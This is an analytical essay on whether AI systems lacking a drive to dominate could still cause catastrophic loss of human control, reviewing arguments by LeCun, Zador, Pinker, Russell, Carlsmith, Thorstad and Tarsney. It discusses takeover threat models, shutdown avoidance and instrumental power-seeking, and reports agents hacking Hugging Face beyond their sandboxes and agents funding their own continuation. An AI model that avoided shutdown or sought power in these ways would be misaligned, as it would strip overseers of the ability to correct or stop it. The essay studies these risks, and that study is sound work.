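# Does influence without agency pose a catastrophic risk?

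## The argument and the terms it depends on

Loss of control is one of the main risks researchers discuss in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). It means that people can no longer direct AI systems, or the institutions that rely on them, and cannot easily regain that ability. Much of the literature describes a system that seeks power and resists correction. Some researchers reply that this description attributes a trait of social animals to machines. They argue that evolution gave humans and other primates a motive to dominate one another, but engineers have no reason to build such a motive into AI systems. Other researchers think people could lose control to systems that want nothing.

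The sceptical argument has three steps:

1. Domination requires an agent with a motivation of its own.
2. AI systems have no such motivation.
3. Therefore AI systems will not dominate people.

A shorter version circulates in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Among 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, they found six lines of reasoning based on the idea that AI lacks the drives that would motivate existential harm because it is designed. Ten others relied on the absence of a credible near-term path to superintelligence. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, so these counts show little more than that people make the argument. The finding that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated is more useful, because the word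 "requires" in the first step also hides a definitional premise.

### Two readings of "requires"

On the conceptual reading, the first step is a claim about what "domination" means. Domination requires an agent who dominates, much as theft requires someone who takes something. Philosophers disagree about whether this definition is right. If it is, the argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that we should not use the word "domination" for these cases. A population that can no longer govern its own food supply is just as badly off whether or not its situation counts as domination.

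On the causal reading, no lasting loss of human control happens unless an agent brings it about and defends it against people who try to undo it. Evidence can count for or against this claim, and only this reading bears on risk. I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between this reading and the definitional one. The first step is easiest to accept as a definition, but the conclusion is reassuring only if it predicts what will happen.

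The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, contains something close to the causal reading. According to the report, dangerous capabilities are not enough for loss of control; systems must also have a "propensity to use" them in ways that conflict with human intentions. But a propensity is a much weaker condition than a drive. It is a tendency in behaviour, whatever its source, and a person could supply it by instructing a system to undermine control.

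Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, drop the requirement. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability without anything else gaining it. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, for example, lose some of their capacity to reach sound verdicts, though no AI system has taken charge of them. This is a good counterexample to the idea that whenever people lose control, something else gains it. It is weaker against the causal reading, which concerns lasting losses, because courts can change their rules of evidence and a sceptic may expect people to repair any damage that no agent acts to preserve.

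The causal reading also exposes a gap in the argument. Even if every lasting loss of control needs an agent, and AI systems lack the motivation to be that agent, a person using AI could be one. The sceptic therefore needs a further premise about people to conclude that no lasting loss will occur.

### Power, domination and disempowerment

Influence is the broadest of the argument's terms. It covers any causal effect, intended or not, on what others do, believe or can choose, so a weather forecast has influence. Power is narrower. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not.

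Power-over need not harm anyone. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Domination is illegitimate power-over, and power-over is plausibly illegitimate when its holder could use it, unchecked, against the interests of the people subject to it. Bales's definition also covers power that its holder never exercises.

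Disempowerment describes what happens to those who lose power. Domination is one form. In another, which Bales calls incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including the ability to get food and shelter and form social ties. In a third, disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, though people could still live comfortably.

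Bales uses these distinctions to rebut a quick argument for alarm, which holds that when one party gains power another must lose it, so powerful AI means powerless humans. The premise is true of domination, which always has a victim, but false of power-to, since a researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. Yet the standard case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to, the resources and abilities that help with almost any objective. The word "power" therefore changes meaning partway through the quick argument, as "requires" can in the sceptic's argument.

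The argument needs more claims to get from AI empowerment to radical human disempowerment, and Bales lists ten on which the case relies. Four concern goals: that some AI systems have them, that some of those goals extend over long periods and large scales, that people cannot control the goals well enough to keep them compatible with human flourishing, and that seeking power helps achieve them. Three concern the means of success: that such systems are far more capable than humans at relevant tasks, that they outnumber humans, and that humans voluntarily hand them substantial power.

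The remaining three describe the circumstances. AI systems must be strong enough to overpower people while still needing human labour or fearing human interference, force must serve them better than trade, and they must gain power in ways that deprive others. Not all ten have to hold. Bales considers the existing arguments for them speculative and the matter unsettled.

That verdict applies to takeover, in which AI systems seize power. Bales mentions that widespread use of AI might instead disempower people by making the world too complex for them to understand and shape, but sets this aside. Whether the causal reading holds depends on that possibility.

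### Three grades of agency

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions based on a picture of the world. It comes in degrees along several dimensions. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* names five: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surroundings, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A coarser scale with three levels is enough for this dispute. At the bottom is a tool that responds to inputs, such as a program that sorts images. In the middle is a system that pursues a goal someone gave it, such as a chess program. At the top is a being with drives of its own, such as an animal that eats without being told to.

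A small change can turn a tool into a system that pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning. An image classifier whose training rewards only statistical fit has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category double weight. A language model that merely reproduces the patterns of human text has no goal, but developers usually add one in later training. Even if they don't, software around the model can write a goal into every input and act on the output. How much agency a system has therefore depends on the whole deployment, not just the model.

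*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) has a similar scale of reactive, goal-directed and self-directed systems, and puts AutoGPT at the top. AutoGPT is a program that uses a language model to break a user's request into tasks and carry them out. It sets objectives, but as means to an end the user chose, so it seems to me to belong in the middle. The word "autonomous" can cause the same confusion. Fabio Tollon points out that engineers use it for systems that act independently of substantive human control, whereas in ethics autonomy has traditionally been a basis for moral responsibility. A system can be autonomous in the engineers' sense, working unsupervised for weeks, without having purposes of its own.

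The claim that AI systems lack motivation is most plausible if it means that they lack the top grade. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as "devoid of intrinsic aims", and *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that AI systems get their intentions from outside. By contrast, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) attributes desires to many AI systems, where a desire is a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. These positions are closer than they sound, because a goal that came from outside can still be a desire in this functional sense.

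The risk depends on whether the middle grade is dangerous enough. The argument that AI systems will seek power assumes they have goals, but it does not assume consciousness or humanlike beliefs and desires, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence*. Systems of the middle grade already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

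### What makes a loss of control catastrophic

Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" for globally devastating harm or for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Because the definition includes autonomy, a loss of control could qualify without mass death. Whether it qualifies depends on how many people it affects, how badly, and how hard it is to undo.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, use "severity" for both the number of people harmed and the degree of harm, and "persistence" for how hard the harm is to interrupt. They reviewed 130 works and found only twelve scenarios concrete enough to place on these two scales, using economic cost as a proxy for both. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion. Bounded loss of control does great damage but people can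 contain it, perhaps at great expense, while strict loss of control means human extinction.

The scheme is practical, and cost is a reasonable proxy for the harm of events like blackouts, which do more economic damage the longer they last. But Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, and money would be a poor measure of it anyway, because a society could grow richer while its members lost all say in how it runs.

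Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be hard or impossible to reverse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that this wording could already cover a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions. The 2026 safety report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, applies only where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Even an irreversible loss may not be catastrophic. For example, a town could permanently lose the ability to operate its telegraph when the last person who knows how dies, without suffering serious harm.

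Irreversibility also gives the causal reading its best support. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate decisions until they can no longer oversee them effectively. They study the active, power-seeking kind because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They accept that control could also be lost without power-seeking, but this leaves open how lasting the loss would be.

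### An invented case: the city grid

Suppose a city's utility buys a system that forecasts electricity demand, and a fixed rule turns each forecast into instructions for power plants and substations. The system has no goal beyond its forecast. It does better than the human dispatchers did, so the utility stops training new ones. Ten years later no one can run the grid by hand, because the old dispatchers have retired and engineers have added batteries, solar plants and car chargers that need new instructions every few seconds, faster than any human team could issue them.

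The system has great influence, which is structural because it comes from the system's place in the grid and not from anything it pursues. It has the lowest grade of agency. If engineers penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because blackouts are worse than idle plants, the system would have a preference in the thin sense above, but nothing else in the story would change. The city depends on the system because switching it off would do more harm than residents will accept. That harm has grown each year, turning dependence into lock-in.

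Chin and colleagues would insist that whether the city has lost control depends on who is asking and at what level. Residents who want the lights on still have them on, but a council that wants to change suppliers, or to decide for itself which districts lose power first in a shortage, cannot do so. This is a modest disempowerment. In Bales's terms, there is little incapacitation until the system fails, then a good deal, and humanity is not disenfranchised. The only one of Bales's ten claims that comes close to holding is that people voluntarily hand over substantial power. "Domination" is a doubtful description, because the forecaster cannot choose whether to use its position.

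This is not a catastrophe either, because other cities still have dispatchers who could teach the skill, and a few expensive years would probably restore manual control. But the case challenges the causal reading, because the city lost control for years although nobody set out to take it and the system did not resist. A sceptic can answer that the city never seriously tried to regain control, or that the real resistance came from a supplier protecting its contract. If every city made the same purchase, and water, hospitals and payments came to rely on similar systems, a failure would affect more people, do more harm and be harder to recover from, even if the systems' goals stayed the same.

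Researchers hold four main positions on what to expect from such cases. Some expect people to keep control because nothing in an AI system drives it to take control or hold on to it. Others think that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to acquire it even if its aim were quite different. A third group argues that competition and dependence can push people out of decisions and keep them out, even if no AI system pursues any goal. A fourth group worries about people who would intentionally use obedient AI systems to gather power for themselves.

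## The view that AI without a drive to dominate will not dominate

People who hold this view disagree about why AI systems lack a drive to dominate. Some trace the drive to evolution and think machines will have it only if someone builds it in. Others think no machine can have a drive of its own, whatever its builders do. A reckless engineer could still create the danger under the first explanation, but not under the second.

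### A drive that comes from evolution

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the evolutionary explanation in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.
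3. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and so reproduce, which is why people tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate.
4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that goes with it.
5. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They give the example of Asian elephants. Females live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. LeCun later argued in a social media post, reported by The Decoder, that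 the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss and that the urge to dominate varies from person to person.

The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate, but weaker evidence that a creature without the drive will not dominate. Male elephants fight because winning gets them something else, and control could similarly be useful for a planning machine's task even if the machine had no appetite for control. People farm chickens for the eggs without needing an urge to rule over them. LeCun and the computer scientist Stuart Russell clashed in 2019 over instrumental convergence, which concerns how many goals would give a machine such a reason to seek control.

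The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is a competitive process. A designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. That is true, but the fact that a benign design is possible does not mean companies will build one.

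Pinker acknowledges that a machine with no wish to dominate might still do great harm by following an order too literally. For example, a machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town. He replies that people clever enough to build such a machine would not put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what they meant. The second reply is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else.

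If an AI system sought power over people in many unrelated tasks, even where power was no help, and nobody had trained it to do so, that would count strongly against the evolutionary explanation. The drive would then have a source other than natural selection or deliberate design. For example, a language model could pick it up from text written by people, who do have the drive, or from further training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Zador, LeCun and Pinker give no argument that these processes could not produce a drive to dominate.

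### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun still expects people to stay in charge, even though he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how scientists will work with AI, and LeCun says "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students. He notes, however, that professors want their students to become independent eventually. LeCun thinks people will preserve their role of directing AI systems, so his forecast is partly about what people will choose to do.

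LeCun's comments on recent incidents are harder to reconcile with the view. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated computing environments that should have contained them.

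If LeCun is right, the agents had no drive of their own and attacked another company, Hugging Face, anyway. The attack was not domination, and better sandboxes might have prevented it. But then safety depended on how well the agents were contained, because their lack of a drive did not protect Hugging Face.

LeCun returned to the subject in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people.

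These grounds differ from those LeCun gave in 2019. A lack of intelligence protects people only until machines become intelligent, which he expects to happen. Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes, but they may not use it. In the hypothetical city with the automated grid, the utility had ten years and let its dispatchers retire during that time.

The systems LeCun wants to build would also have goals. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he described future AI as "objective-driven", with built-in guardrails that make it safe by construction. In the conversation with Manyika, he explains that someone would specify a target state, and the system would use a model of how the world responds to actions to search for a series of interventions that leads there. Such a system has the middle grade of agency, and its safety would depend on the guardrails,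 which LeCun compares to the engineering and regulation that keep aircraft safe. He may well be right that engineers can build guardrails that hold, but he would need evidence about guardrails to show it, which the example of elephants doesn't provide.

### Whether a machine can have a will

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), that computers can outperform people at many tasks but can never seek power. They argue that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers lack. In their view, a computer has no consciousness and therefore no intentions, and its internal states are just the states of the algorithms it runs.

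Landgrebe and Smith used this argument against the philosopher Jonathan Simon, who had suggested that machines might outdo people at the tasks by which people gain power, even if there are limits to how well machines can cope with the world. They replied that Simon had overlooked the need for a will. But Simon's point was about performance, and a chess program can win without wanting to in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

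It is hard to say what evidence could count against Landgrebe and Smith's view. If a system locked its operators out, they could reply that it had only computed what its engineers set it up to compute. That would save their claim about the will, but they could no longer use it to predict that operators will keep their access. One of their own examples is also awkward for them. A nuclear reactor has no will, yet they describe it as an engineered system whose behaviour people can predict until it gets out of control.

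Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that only living things set their own goals. A cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble in the cell's regulated interior. Some of them form the membrane, which keeps the interior regulated by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, and the cell must keep them all going or die. Every organism therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to go on existing, and acts to achieve it. This takes no thought, since even a bacterium swims towards food.

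An algorithm does no such work to keep existing. People supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on, and they can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. Nothing is at stake for it, so Jaeger concludes that it "cannot want or need anything".

According to Jaeger, an artificial agent would need a design that gives rise to goals from within, software that builds its own hardware, and materials much more adaptable than any now available. If anyone ever creates one, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory. A machine that built and maintained itself would therefore fit his theory. A system that set its own goals without making itself would refute it. Jaeger answers apparent cases by tracing the program's goals back, however indirectly, to the people who wrote it, trained it or supplied its data.

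Even if Jaeger is right, he has ruled out only the highest grade of agency. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can select among tasks without direct human intervention. He considers it extremely unlikely that a general AI with its own aims will operate freely outside the environment its makers set up, partly because software can affect the world only through its users or through connections that people provide. But in 2026 people provide many such connections. OpenAI's agents, which were neither alive nor general AI in Jaeger's sense, still acted well outside their sandboxes.

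### The separate claim that general AI is impossible

Landgrebe, Smith and Jaeger also doubt that anyone will build general AI with present methods, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone will build it with any machine. By general AI they mean roughly a system that can handle the range of problems that people can. Pinker thought the concept "barely coherent". Whether general AI can be built is a separate question from whether AI would have a will, since a machine could be very capable without having a will, or the reverse.

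Landgrebe and Smith argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can engineer human intelligence. They say that to build a device that meets a specification, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. No such model exists for complex systems like the brain, whose behaviour is chaotic and depends on context, and Landgrebe and Smith think none is possible. Their claim about what engineers need is weak. Developers of language models do not start from a model of the brain and cannot predict in detail what their systems will do. They train the systems and see what works, and Landgrebe himself has compared the design of such networks to alchemy.

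The predictions that accompanied these arguments have held up poorly. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that ChatGPT could respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, and that even a program that beats everyone at the board game Go cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not met before. By late 2026, AI systems had settled open problems in mathematics that specialists had worked on for decades, and the solutions could not have been in the training data because nobody had found them. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that this isn't intelligence, which they define as a sudden, fitting response to a new situation without trial and error, but a definition of intelligence is little help in predicting how capable machines will become.

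Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build general AI and that each existing system was an "idiot savant", with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. Several companies now openly pursue general AI, and a single language model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a contract. LeCun said in Seoul that present AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but even he made an exception for mathematics and software.

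Jaeger's view fits this evidence better. He had already allowed that algorithms outperform people at well-defined tasks, including mathematical proofs with many steps, so the new proofs do not refute him. Software agents are harder for him to explain, because he held that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, yet agents now work for many hours to turn loosely worded requests into working programs. He could reply that they imitate an ability they do not have, but that would make little difference to someone whose servers they were attacking.

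None of this shows that machines have a will, and an AI system's ability to find a proof is no evidence that it wants anything. But while AI systems were weak, a sceptic could say that they had neither the ability nor the motive to dominate people. Now that they are more capable, the sceptic's case depends much more on the claim about motive.

### Harms the view allows

Holders of this view still think AI can cause harm. Zador and LeCun expect that people will almost certainly use it as a weapon. They also list failures in life-critical applications, greater inequality and the loss of many jobs as risks, citing one study's estimate that AI may eventually displace 47% of US jobs. In the worst case they describe, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war. They write that even these robots would remain under human command, and that only humans would be to blame.

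That would be a catastrophe, but Zador and LeCun deny that the robots would start it. They therefore identify who would be responsible for a disaster but give no reason to expect that people will avoid one.

Pinker concedes less. He accepts that automation will eliminate jobs, though slowly, and thinks policy can match idle workers with work that still needs doing. Jaeger worries about deceptive uses of AI and calls regulation urgent. He ends by asking why people would voluntarily delegate their agency to a machine that has none. The question is rhetorical, but people delegate to such machines all the time because it saves effort.

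### Fjelland's reply

Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against general AI but argues that computers may still rule the world, though not literally. He thinks the real problem is how technology changes the people who use it, and that Karel Čapek missed this in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the machines rebel and set out to exterminate humanity. Fjelland does not expect such a rebellion.

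Part of Fjelland's case is that a false belief helps computers to rule. He says many leading people in Silicon Valley think that technical progress is inevitable and that inventors merely discover what was bound to come. He considers this bad metaphysics and traces it to the scientific revolution, when thinkers such as Descartes stopped distinguishing natural things from artificial ones. He does not explain how the belief helps computers to rule, but presumably people who think nobody can steer a technology will not try to.

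The rest concerns what he calls the degeneration effect, the decline of skills that people no longer practise. One of his examples is a passenger flight from Newark to Buffalo. The autopilot had been flying for about an hour when the plane began to lose lift, and it then switched itself off, as designed. The captain reacted quickly but pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and everyone on board died. Another example is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, whose satellite navigation antenna failed on the way from Bermuda to Boston in 1995. The ship drifted off course for thirty hours without the crew noticing. An officer who failed to see an expected buoy trusted the equipment and did not report that the buoy was missing, and the ship ran onto a sandbank.

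Fjelland thinks the same can happen to reading and writing. He grants that some losses are worth accepting. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, and it probably did, but few people would give up writing for a better memory. Fjelland argues that losing the practice of composing texts is different, because people come to understand a subject partly by writing about it, much as students learn mathematics by working through exercises. If chatbots do the writing, people may lose the ability to read long texts and think independently. They may also fail to notice the loss, since a machine that always gives an answer makes its users feel they know everything.

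Fjelland's examples show that people can lose a skill by relying on a machine that has no desires, and that this loss can cause deaths. That is much weaker than showing that such a machine could rule the world. Airlines can retrain their pilots, and a shipping company can tell its officers to look for buoys. To challenge the causal reading of the sceptic's argument, Fjelland would have to show that people lose the skills they need to take back control, and lose them faster than they can relearn them. Two accidents and some reflections on students can't establish that. Better evidence would have to come from measuring people's skills before and after they start to rely on AI.

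Landgrebe and Smith agree with him that heavy use of digital systems can lead to a decline in people's cognitive skills, and they add the example of finding one's way with a map. They then give three reasons for leaving the matter out of their book. The first is that the book is about whether people can create intelligence, and the value of technology is a topic for sociologists. The second is that every technology destroys some parts of a culture while others emerge. The third is that most people behave in stereotyped ways anyway, so a new device only moves them from one habit to another, "from the rosary to the iPhone".

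This does not meet Fjelland's point. An author may choose a topic, but this book's title predicts who will rule the world, and Fjelland proposed only changing the title and dropping the subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. Cultures do gain abilities as well as lose them, but that doesn't show that the new abilities would let people run things without the machines. The remark about habits is the weakest of the three replies, because it contradicts the decline in skills that Landgrebe and Smith have just accepted and treats the users of technology as people with few intellectual interests, for whom it hardly matters how they spend their time. Fjelland's examples were a pilot and a ship's officer, and it mattered to their passengers whether the two kept their skills.

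## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

People who hold this view accept that domination needs an agent, but they deny that the agent needs a drive to dominate, because power would help it achieve almost any other goal. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources, gathering information and stopping anyone from changing their goals. If the claim is right, a system with the middle grade of agency could be dangerous, because the argument applies whether the goal came from the system itself or from a user.

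### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun and Zador in 2019, in an online discussion of their article preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody built hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct into the robot.

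Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch the robot off with probability *q*. The robot's expected value is 1 − *q* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever *q* is above zero, even if *q* is one in a million.

This assumes that the robot faces no penalty for pressing the button. If there is a penalty *c*, the robot should press only when *c* is smaller than *q*. Most of the discussion was in effect about the size of *c*. Zador thought it would be large, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun thought designers would make it large by penalising harm to people, and that they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes. Russell's mathematics was correct, but it could not show that anyone would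 build the robot he described.

Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and that there was no hope of working out the right one in advance. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which showed that people can change an objective when it causes trouble. Russell took the same fact as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both points are fair, but Facebook's software had no means of preventing the change, and instrumental convergence is about systems that could prevent it. An engineer about to rewrite such a system's goal is as much of an obstacle to that goal as someone about to switch the system off. LeCun's remedy is therefore least reliable for these systems, which are also the ones people would most need to correct.

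LeCun also noted that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay switched on. That is a good point about tasks that end, but it doesn't apply to a goal like running a company. He claimed that a machine designed only to stop a rogue machine would always win if the two had similar computing resources, but the defending machine would need safe goals too. Finally, he argued that instrumental goals must be weak compared with built-in ones, because orangutans, which are not social animals, don't dominate each other. But an animal that lives mostly alone has little to gain by ruling others, so we wouldn't expect orangutans to try even if instrumental convergence is true.

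The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people can fix the problem of misaligned goals, while Russell was not. If so, the three disagreed less about how machines would reason than about how reliable the safeguards would be and need to be.

### What Carlsmith thinks power-seeking requires

Russell's robot knows about the button, cares only about coffee and is certain that the button works. Real AI systems may differ in all three ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI system is "going rogue" when it tries to gain power in ways its developers did not intend. He sorts the conditions necessary for this into agency, motivation and incentives.

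The agency conditions require that planning drive the system's behaviour. A language model may be able to write a plan without acting on it. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and understand the world well enough to notice ways to gain power and recognise that power would be useful.

The motivation conditions require the system to care at least a little about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period. For example, extra computing power might help a system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, but the system wouldn't have time to steal it and then use it.

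The incentive conditions require that going rogue be the system's best option overall, not just that power would be useful to it. Carlsmith thinks researchers often neglect these conditions, and he includes his own earlier work in the criticism. Whether the system's best rogue option beats its best alternative depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how much it objects to what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be and how likely success is.

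Carlsmith's own example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she values keeping her job at 50, a successful theft at 100 and getting caught at −200. If her chance of success is 90%, attempting the theft is worth 70 to her, leaving scruples aside, so she will try it unless her dislike of stealing outweighs the gain of 20. If her chance is 80%, the attempt is worth only 40, and she will stay honest even if she has no scruples. Money is useful to her in both cases, but a small difference in the odds can change her decision.

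Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close, because such systems are useful. He thinks existing agents already meet many of them. Whether systems will plan over long periods is less certain, since many tasks are short, but people will also want help with long ones, such as growing a company over five years or managing a pension. He considers the case for the incentive conditions much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

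Carlsmith argues that the classic argument rests on an extreme assumption, that one AI system could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system would have little to fear from failure, and if it objected to one route it could choose another. Even a mild preference for having power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Without this assumption, the argument depends on the details of what the system wants and what it could get away with. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid a world with one such system, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems, which might join forces against people or each stop taking instructions. LeCun's defending machines would carry the same risk.

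### Thorstad's objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three easily confused claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power. The third is that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes it.

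He does not dispute the first claim. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals does not have to sacrifice all the others for one of them. The third claim is even harder to establish, since many people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

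One common defence of the third claim is that developers will train systems on goals that differ from what people want. Thorstad agrees that this happens. In one experiment, an agent meant to water tomatoes was rewarded for having few visibly dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such cases involve simple systems and mild errors, and that a system with a good grasp of morality is unlikely to make a catastrophic error. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows what the model writes when asked about an obvious atrocity, not how a model acts in the middle of a long task.

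The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, the best choice tends to be the one that keeps more options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can be shut down, which leads to one possible future, or stay on and choose among four others. If you shuffle the agent's values at random across the five futures, it will prefer shutdown only one time in five, so most agents of this kind would avoid shutdown.

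Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and a further argument is needed to show that this leads to disempowering people. For example, an agent could keep its options open in order to save whales.

His second objection is that the threat might be easy to remove. Designers could replace shutdown with a "Dreamland" of many connected states, in which the agent does something harmless like counting sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states, then by the same shuffling the agent's favourite future will be there five times out of six, so most agents would choose to enter. Replying that a sensible agent would see that the twenty states are much alike and ignore their number would undermine the original argument, which relied on the number of futures open to an agent to predict what it will choose.

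The third and most important objection is that we can infer little about an agent that came from a particular training process from what most possible agents would do. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he didn't end up with those values by luck. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be more possible agents who would choose to harm her, but he would be no more likely to be one of them.

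This is a strong objection to counting possible goals, but it does not show that actual training produces good goals. Thorstad assumes that a superintelligent system would be reasonably capable of moral learning and that its training would be reasonably well chosen, but whether training is good enough is an empirical question.

### What Tarsney proves

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the more modest claim that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever one's goals are. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent can still bring about some range of lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. Roughly, an agent has more power when this range is wider.

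Tarsney assumes that the agent always maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the lottery with the best average result by its own values. He treats those values as random to represent complete ignorance about them. Every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite, no pattern of values is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

Under these conditions, if one option gives the agent every lottery that another gives and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and may give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has, and can do other things as well.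 A weaker version of the result covers some options that lead to different outcomes, provided that relabelling the outcomes would make one range contain the other with room to spare.

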